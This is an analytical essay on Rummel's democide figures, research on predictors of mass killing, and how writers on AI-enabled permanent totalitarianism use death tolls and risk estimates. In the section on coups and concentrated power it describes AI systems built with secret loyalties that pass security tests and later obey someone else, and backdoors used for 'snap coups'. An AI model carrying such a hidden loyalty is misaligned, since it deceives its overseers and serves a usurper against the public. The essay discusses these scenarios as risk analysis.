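This is good evidence for a moderate version of Rummel's thesis. It also avoids the disputes over his numbers, because Harff asked only whether an episode occurred. A campaign that killed 5,000 people counts the same as the one in Cambodia, so her result doesn't explain why some regimes kill thousands and others kill millions.

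Harff's study may also understate how much full democracy helps, because it covers only countries already in crisis, and full democracies rarely fall into crisis. Partial democracies, especially poor ones, do so more often than autocracies. This matters for Rummel's conclusion that spreading democratic freedom would virtually end democide. Harff considered that wishful thinking and noted that failed attempts at democratisation had contributed to mass murder in Rwanda and Burundi.

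### Civil war and ideology

Other researchers agree more about war than about regime type. Krain's *State-Sponsored Mass Murder* (1997) found that involvement in civil war was the most consistent predictor of genocide and politicide. Krain concluded that political upheavals, which give leaders an opening to attack their opponents, predict the start and severity of the killing better than the concentration of power does.

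Hoeffler (2016), in *Development and the Risk of Mass Atrocities*, reviewed the statistical literature and also found civil war to be one of the most reliable predictors. About 93 percent of mass atrocities between 1900 and 2013 took place during wars within states. Several teams found that democracy lowers the risk, while others found little effect, or an effect that disappeared once they accounted for income. Aydin and Gates found that the risk depends on whether institutions limit the executive's power, which supports Rummel's mechanism better than his division of governments into three types.

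The results also depend on the data used. In *Explaining the onset of mass killing, 1949-87*, Wayman and Tago (2010) ran the same kind of analysis on Rummel's cases and on Harff's. According to Hoeffler, autocracy and communism were statistically significant only with Rummel's. Wayman and Tago explained the difference by arguing that autocracies, especially communist ones, are more inclined to kill people indiscriminately, which only Rummel counted, than to try to destroy a particular group.

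More recent work has focused on leaders and their beliefs. In a 2018 article, Nam Kyu Kim found that leaders who came to power through revolution were more likely than others to start mass killings. Jonathan Leader Maynard argued in *Ideology and Mass Killing* (2022) that ideology usually contributes to mass killing through extreme ideas about security, which persuade leaders that some group of civilians is a dangerous enemy. He gave less weight to utopian plans.

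Most of these studies start after 1945 and count episodes rather than deaths, so they reveal little about the few regimes responsible for most of Rummel's deaths. Stalin's Great Terror and the famine in China both happened in peacetime. Harff attributed the huge death tolls in the Soviet Union, China, Nazi Germany and Cambodia to attempts to remake society according to an ideology. But all four regimes had both unchecked power and a radical ideology, so it is not possible to tell from their records how much each contributed.

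### Why totalitarian regimes killed

In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) developed the ideological explanation further. He argued that totalitarian governments needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and used most of it to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants of the state. In his account, people resist this change, so rulers threaten them and carry out the threats on a massive scale to make them credible. Some people cannot become what the regime wants. An aristocrat cannot acquire working-class parents, and a Jew could not become an "Aryan". The regime builds special prisons for these people or murders them.

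If Caplan is right, a regime that stops trying to remake people should be able to kill far less and still survive. He noted in a 2005 Econlib post that the Soviet Union greatly reduced its killing after Stalin died in 1953, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao died in 1976.

Rummel's own figures fall steeply after Stalin and Mao. He attributed nearly 50 million deaths to the Soviet government for 1929–53, or about 2 million a year, and 6.9 million for 1954–87, or about 200,000 a year. For China, leaving out the famine deaths he added later, his figures fall from about 1.3 million a year in 1949–75 to about 73,000 a year in 1976–87. His Soviet figures are far too high, but the decline is not in doubt. Stalin's successors released about half of the camp prisoners within months of his death. The Soviet Communist Party ruled for 38 years after Stalin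 died, and the Chinese party is still in power half a century after Mao's death.

These declines are evidence against any simple link between regime type and killing, since both countries remained one-party dictatorships. Rummel could reply that power had become less concentrated, and he acknowledged that the Politburo, the party's top committee, may have restrained Soviet leaders in the 1970s. But he gave each regime a single power score and death toll for its whole time in power, so his tests could not detect such a change.

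The declines fit Caplan's account, but they don't prove it. By 1953, Stalin had killed or imprisoned most people who might have organised against the party, and the survivors had learned to be afraid. His successors may have been able to rule with little killing because he had killed so many. If so, more of the early terror helped keep the party in power than Caplan allows, even if a regime that has lasted for decades no longer needs to repeat it.

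## How arguments about AI and permanent totalitarian rule use the death tolls

Several writers who warn that AI could make totalitarian rule permanent begin with the number of people such regimes killed in the twentieth century. They usually put it at over 100 million. The main accounts that give a figure don't cite Rummel for it.

### Where the numbers come from

Caplan's chapter on the totalitarian threat in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic 2008) opens with the claim that totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians. He attributed about 20 million deaths to the Soviet Union, 25 million to Nazi Germany and 65 million to Maoist China, a total of 110 million. He took these figures from *The Black Book of Communism* and a history of fascism by Stanley Payne, and Rummel does not appear in his references.

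In the late 1990s, Caplan ran an online Museum of Communism, where he used the ranking in Rummel's *Death by Government* to show that five of the ten deadliest regimes of the century were communist. He then considered the Soviet government the worst killer and China's the second worst. By 2008 he had reversed the order, and his Soviet figure was less than a third of Rummel's. His total therefore avoids the largest known error in Rummel's data. But it includes 30 million deaths from the Great Leap Forward famine, and would fall to about 80 million if those deaths were not counted as killings.

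*Totalitarianism*, a reference article on the EA Forum, gives a higher toll of over 125 million. The forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The article cites an encyclopedia entry, also called *Totalitarianism*, by the economist Peter Bernholz (2004). Bernholz may have drawn on Rummel, who attributed 128 million deaths to Nazi Germany and the communist megamurderers. The closeness of the two figures is weak evidence of this, because adding the *Black Book*'s 94 million for communist regimes to 25 million for Nazi Germany gives a similar total of 119 million.

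80,000 Hours describes the death toll in two ways in its profile of the problem and gives no source for either. It states that totalitarian regimes killed over 100 million people in less than 100 years, and its newsletter introducing the profile, *Why Orwell would hate AI*, opens with the same claim. Elsewhere in the profile, it lists seven events, including the Holocaust, the Great Leap Forward and the war crimes of imperial Japan, and estimates that together they claimed "tens of millions, and perhaps over 100 million, lives".

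The cautious wording suits that list better. Its figures add up to between 50 and 54 million deaths: Snyder's 6 to 9 million for Stalin, 30 million for the Chinese famine, about 6 million each for the Holocaust and for Japan's killings, 2 million for Cambodia, and up to 1 million for the Cultural Revolution. The total for all totalitarian regimes could still exceed 100 million, because the list omits deaths in China's labour camps and most Nazi killings outside the Holocaust.

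None of these accounts uses Rummel's figure of 262 million, and there is no good evidence that writers on AI use it widely. Rummel counted killing by every kind of government, so the figure would suit an argument against state control of AI in general. It would be misleading in an argument about totalitarianism, because at least 80 million of the deaths occurred under other kinds of rule.

### How AI could make a regime permanent

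Totalitarian regimes killed vast numbers of people but did not last. According to 80,000 Hours, they fell through some combination of foreign enemies, resistance at home and failure to find successors who would keep the system going. The argument is that if AI removed all three threats, a future regime could go on harming people for centuries or millennia.

Foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany after 12 years and the Khmer Rouge after less than four. A state with much better AI than its rivals might conquer them or threaten them into submission, and then watch for anyone who began to catch up. At home, surveillance and lie detection could expose opponents before they organised. Dictatorships have long been vulnerable to soldiers refusing orders they consider unjust, and autonomous weapons would remove that weakness.

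To solve the problem of succession, a dictator could instruct an AI system to go on enforcing his policies after his death. Its operators could make many copies of it and use error-correcting software to keep its goals from changing. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* had already made a version of this point in 2023, noting that regimes have often been vulnerable when a dictator died, and that AI systems could provide continuity because they would be hard to "kill".

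Caplan thought some of the three limits mattered much more than others. He thought popular resistance had hardly mattered, since Stalin and Mao were secure even while millions starved, and both ruled until they died. In his view, totalitarianism ended in both countries because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain it.

He attributed their change of heart partly to the existence of freer and richer countries. Senior officials were the most likely to see those countries for themselves, and many lost faith in their own system. A regime can prevent this by cutting off contact, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but it then stops learning from other countries and falls behind them economically and militarily. If every country were totalitarian, rulers would no longer face this choice. They could let science and the economy stagnate, because no rival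 would overtake them.

For this reason, Caplan doubted that better surveillance of ordinary citizens would make totalitarian regimes last longer. He worried more about tools that could find secret doubters inside the ruling party, such as brain scans and genetic tests, and about medicine that could keep a dictator alive indefinitely. If he was right, the argument about AI depends mainly on succession. Direct evidence is also hardest to get on succession, since nobody has observed an AI system hold to a ruler's goals for generations.

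### Recent work on coups and concentrated power

Much of the recent literature is about how AI could help someone take and keep power, and its arguments don't depend on a particular death toll. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that anyone planning a coup today needs human supporters. Military or political leaders could replace those supporters with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could also build systems with a secret loyalty, such as military robots that pass security tests and later obey someone else. *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

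*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) extends this reasoning from seizing power to keeping it. Rulers can never be certain that human supporters will stay loyal, but they might be able to make AI supporters permanently loyal. Advanced AI might also let people make binding commitments that last indefinitely. With these tools and no competing states, the constitution of a global government could last an extremely long time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds a corporate route, in which a few companies' advantages in data and computing power keep growing until competitors cannot catch up.

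Concentrated power might also be fragile. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) raises the possibility of "snap coups" in a state that has won a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. An engineer or a foreign hacker could plant a backdoor in the system and take control of everything it runs. The possibility of such coups makes a thousand-year rule by one person less likely. A coup would not necessarily free the population, though, because the new ruler would inherit the same weapons and surveillance.

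*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems already in use under different kinds of government. The features that help authoritarian control, such as centralised personal data and gaps in oversight, also occur in democracies and do not require very advanced AI. But such systems are still far from a permanent regime, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment. Someone who predicts it has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why nobody can correct the situation afterwards. Twentieth-century death tolls help explain the harm, since they show what some unchecked rulers did, but they can't help explain why nobody could correct it, because the deadliest regimes all fell or became much less violent.

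*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* draws on past atrocities more directly, using the Holocaust and Stalin's Great Purge to illustrate what fanatics do with power. It recommends preventing AI-enabled coups partly because fanatics tend to seize power. This argument relies on particular cases, so it does not need a worldwide death toll.

### What the probabilities measure

80,000 Hours made a rough estimate of the risk over about the next century. It put the chance that technology makes permanent rule possible at 25 percent, the chance that someone then tries to establish it at 25 percent, and the chance that the attempt succeeds at 5 percent:

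0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 ≈ 0.003, or about 0.3 percent

The organisation said it was very uncertain about all three numbers. It chose a low figure for success partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist, so the low figure does not justify resisting less.

Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge during the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. The 80,000 Hours newsletter puts the risk at "much less than 1%" and adds that others have estimated as much as 5 percent. These estimates are closer than they look. If the risk were the same in every century, 5 percent over a thousand years would be about 0.5 percent per century, which is close to 0.3 percent.

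The estimates concern different events, so their closeness doesn't show agreement. Caplan's scenario requires a world government, which he expected to take centuries to form, so he presumably thought the risk in the next hundred years was below his average. 80,000 Hours also considered a regime that entrenches itself in one large country and never rules the world.

Caplan's estimate depends heavily on politics. He lowered it to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not fall during the thousand years, and raised it to 25 percent if only one country remains. Technology policy changed it much less. If genetic screening for personality became cheap and accurate, he put the risk at 3 percent if parents were free to decide how to use it and at 10 percent under extensive government regulation. He offered all these numbers as guesses to make disagreements clearer. In a 2008 post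 on Econlib, he repeated the 5 percent estimate but wrote that anyone who feared for their own future because of his chapter was taking him too seriously.

### Multiplying deaths by time

One way to combine a death toll with such a probability is to calculate expected deaths:

expected deaths = probability × duration in centuries × deaths per century

If a permanent regime has a 0.3 percent chance of arising and would kill 100 million people per century for ten centuries, the expected death toll is 0.003 × 10 × 100 million = 3 million. This is an average over all possible futures, and in 99.7 percent of them the regime never exists.

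| Deaths per century | Lasts 1 century | Lasts 10 centuries | Lasts 100 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.3 million | 3 million | 30 million |
| 262 million | 0.8 million | 7.9 million | 79 million |

Replacing 100 million with Rummel's 262 million multiplies the result by 2.6, while extending the regime from one century to ten multiplies it by 10. If the chance of success in the 80,000 Hours estimate were 20 percent instead of 5, the result would be four times as large. The choice of death toll, despite decades of argument about Rummel's total, therefore affects the result less than guesses about the probability and duration of events that have never happened.

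The calculation also uses the twentieth-century total as the rate for a future regime, although that total came from several regimes that each ruled part of the world for part of the century. A world government would rule everyone, and if it killed people at Rummel's average rate for Communist China, one person in 952 a year, it would kill about 840 million people per century in a world of 8 billion. At his rate for China after Mao, about 73,000 a year among roughly a billion people, it would kill about 60 million. These two estimates, both based on the rule of the same party, differ by a factor of 14, far more than the factor of 2.6 between 100 and 262 million.

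Deaths may not rise in proportion to how long a regime lasts, either. A regime that killed 100 million people in its first century and 10 million in each of the next nine would kill 190 million in a thousand years. Multiplying the first century's toll by ten would give an estimate of 1 billion.

### Whether a secure regime would kill less

Killing fell steeply in the Soviet Union after Stalin and in China after Mao, although the same parties stayed in power. Caplan concluded from the later Soviet period that a government can keep a nation afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. He also thought drugs or genetic engineering might produce a population that wanted to obey, as in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. Rulers who could do this would have little need for the terror that he thought earlier regimes had used to reshape people.

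But a secure regime would also have fewer reasons to keep its people alive. Dictators have always needed people to grow food, work in factories and fight. If machines did this work, a ruler would lose little by letting a troublesome region starve, and no foreign government could intervene or take in refugees. However, a state that did not need human labour would have no economic reason to run labour camps, where Rummel thought most Soviet victims had died.

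Even a regime that did not want to kill might let many people die by mistake. Caplan noted that people under totalitarian rule are afraid to report bad news, because a warning sounds like dissent. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. A world regime with the same problems could overlook a famine or an epidemic, and nobody outside it would be able to help. But totalitarian governments have been good at tasks they could accomplish by concentrating resources, so such a regime might deal well with the disasters it noticed.

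Whether a permanent regime would keep killing depends largely on why its rulers kill. If they do it to defeat opponents or change how people behave, they can stop once they have succeeded. The Nazis murdered Jews because of who they were, so Jews could not save themselves by obeying. A secure regime with a similar ideology might kill everyone in the group it condemned and then choose another. The twentieth-century totals combine both kinds of killing, so they are not evidence of which kind a future regime would be more likely to commit.

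Using the tolls as evidence of what totalitarian rulers are willing to do avoids most of these difficulties. The argument is that several regimes starved, shot or worked to death millions of people when they had the chance, so it would be reckless to give any ruler permanent power. This doesn't depend on a future regime killing at the old rate, and it would be almost as strong with 50 million deaths as with 262 million. It is a sound use of the evidence, but it supports only a claim about danger. 80,000 Hours writes that the longer such states last, "the more harm they could potentially do". The word "potentially" is important because the death toll alone cannot show that harm would grow with time.

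### What a death toll leaves out

The formula above counts only deaths, so it leaves out other harms of totalitarian rule. If a regime ruled 8 billion people for a thousand years and imprisoned its critics but never killed anyone, the formula would give zero expected deaths. Yet people would have lived a total of 8 trillion years under its control, many of them in fear. For the twentieth century, the EA Forum article adds the lost quality of life of everyone who lived under totalitarian rule to the 125 million deaths.

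Permanence is a further harm. The Soviet terror of 1937 ended, and many children of those who lived through it saw the Communist Party lose power. Under stable totalitarianism, no later generation would have that chance. For this reason, the EA Forum article treats a global and stable regime as a possible *existential risk*, a term that covers the permanent loss of humanity's prospects as well as extinction. 80,000 Hours considers such a regime as bad as extinction or even worse, and Caplan wrote that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. He had just noted that about three quarters of Cambodians survived the Khmer Rouge, so he did not judge the two outcomes by deaths alone.

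The victims of a permanent totalitarian state might include AI systems. 80,000 Hours suggests that if advanced AI systems deserve moral consideration, an oppressive state could deny them any protection and use them in ways that make them suffer. Nobody knows whether AI systems can suffer, and the history of human dictatorships provides no evidence either way. If AI systems can suffer, a state might be able to run more of them than it has human subjects.

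These harms make lock-in look worse than it would from expected deaths alone, but they also make it harder to estimate how bad lock-in would be. Two people could agree on every death toll and still disagree about whether a peaceful, permanent dictatorship would be worse than a short, murderous one.

### The dispute over world government

Some proposals for preventing a global catastrophe would give international bodies the power to monitor dangerous technology and enforce rules. Caplan warned that fear of such catastrophes could lead countries to accept a world government, which might then become totalitarian with no free country left outside it. He imagined a global environmental agency gradually taking over so much economic policy that it became a political union, much as he thought the European Economic Community had grown into the European Union.

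Bostrom disagreed in correspondence that Caplan reported in a footnote, suggesting that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one better than the present system does. He also thought that a country with a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology could use it to subjugate the rest of the world, so keeping countries separate would not remove the danger. Caplan replied that modern communications made it very unlikely that anyone could keep such a breakthrough to themselves for long enough. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* takes Bostrom's scenario seriously, since the first state to build superintelligence might use it to shut down every other AI programme by force and make its own dominance permanent.

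80,000 Hours shares Caplan's concern but thinks strong international institutions might still be needed to prevent catastrophes, and says it does not know how to weigh the two risks against each other. It suggests research into which dangers require global action and which individual states can manage, and into rules that restrict people's freedom as little as possible. The concern persists among people who work on AI risk. In August 2026, Jordan Arel posted on the EA Forum about the fear that some proposed international agreements could lead to permanent dictatorships.

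Caplan accepted that if humanity were doomed without decisive action, a small risk of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil. His estimates also allow for international cooperation, because he put the risk at only 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not fall. A treaty that lets inspectors into data centres does not merge the countries that sign it. The remaining disagreement is about whether the inspection agency would stay limited. If its members kept their own armies and could withdraw, it would be harder for a dictator to exploit but less able to stop a powerful state that refused inspection.
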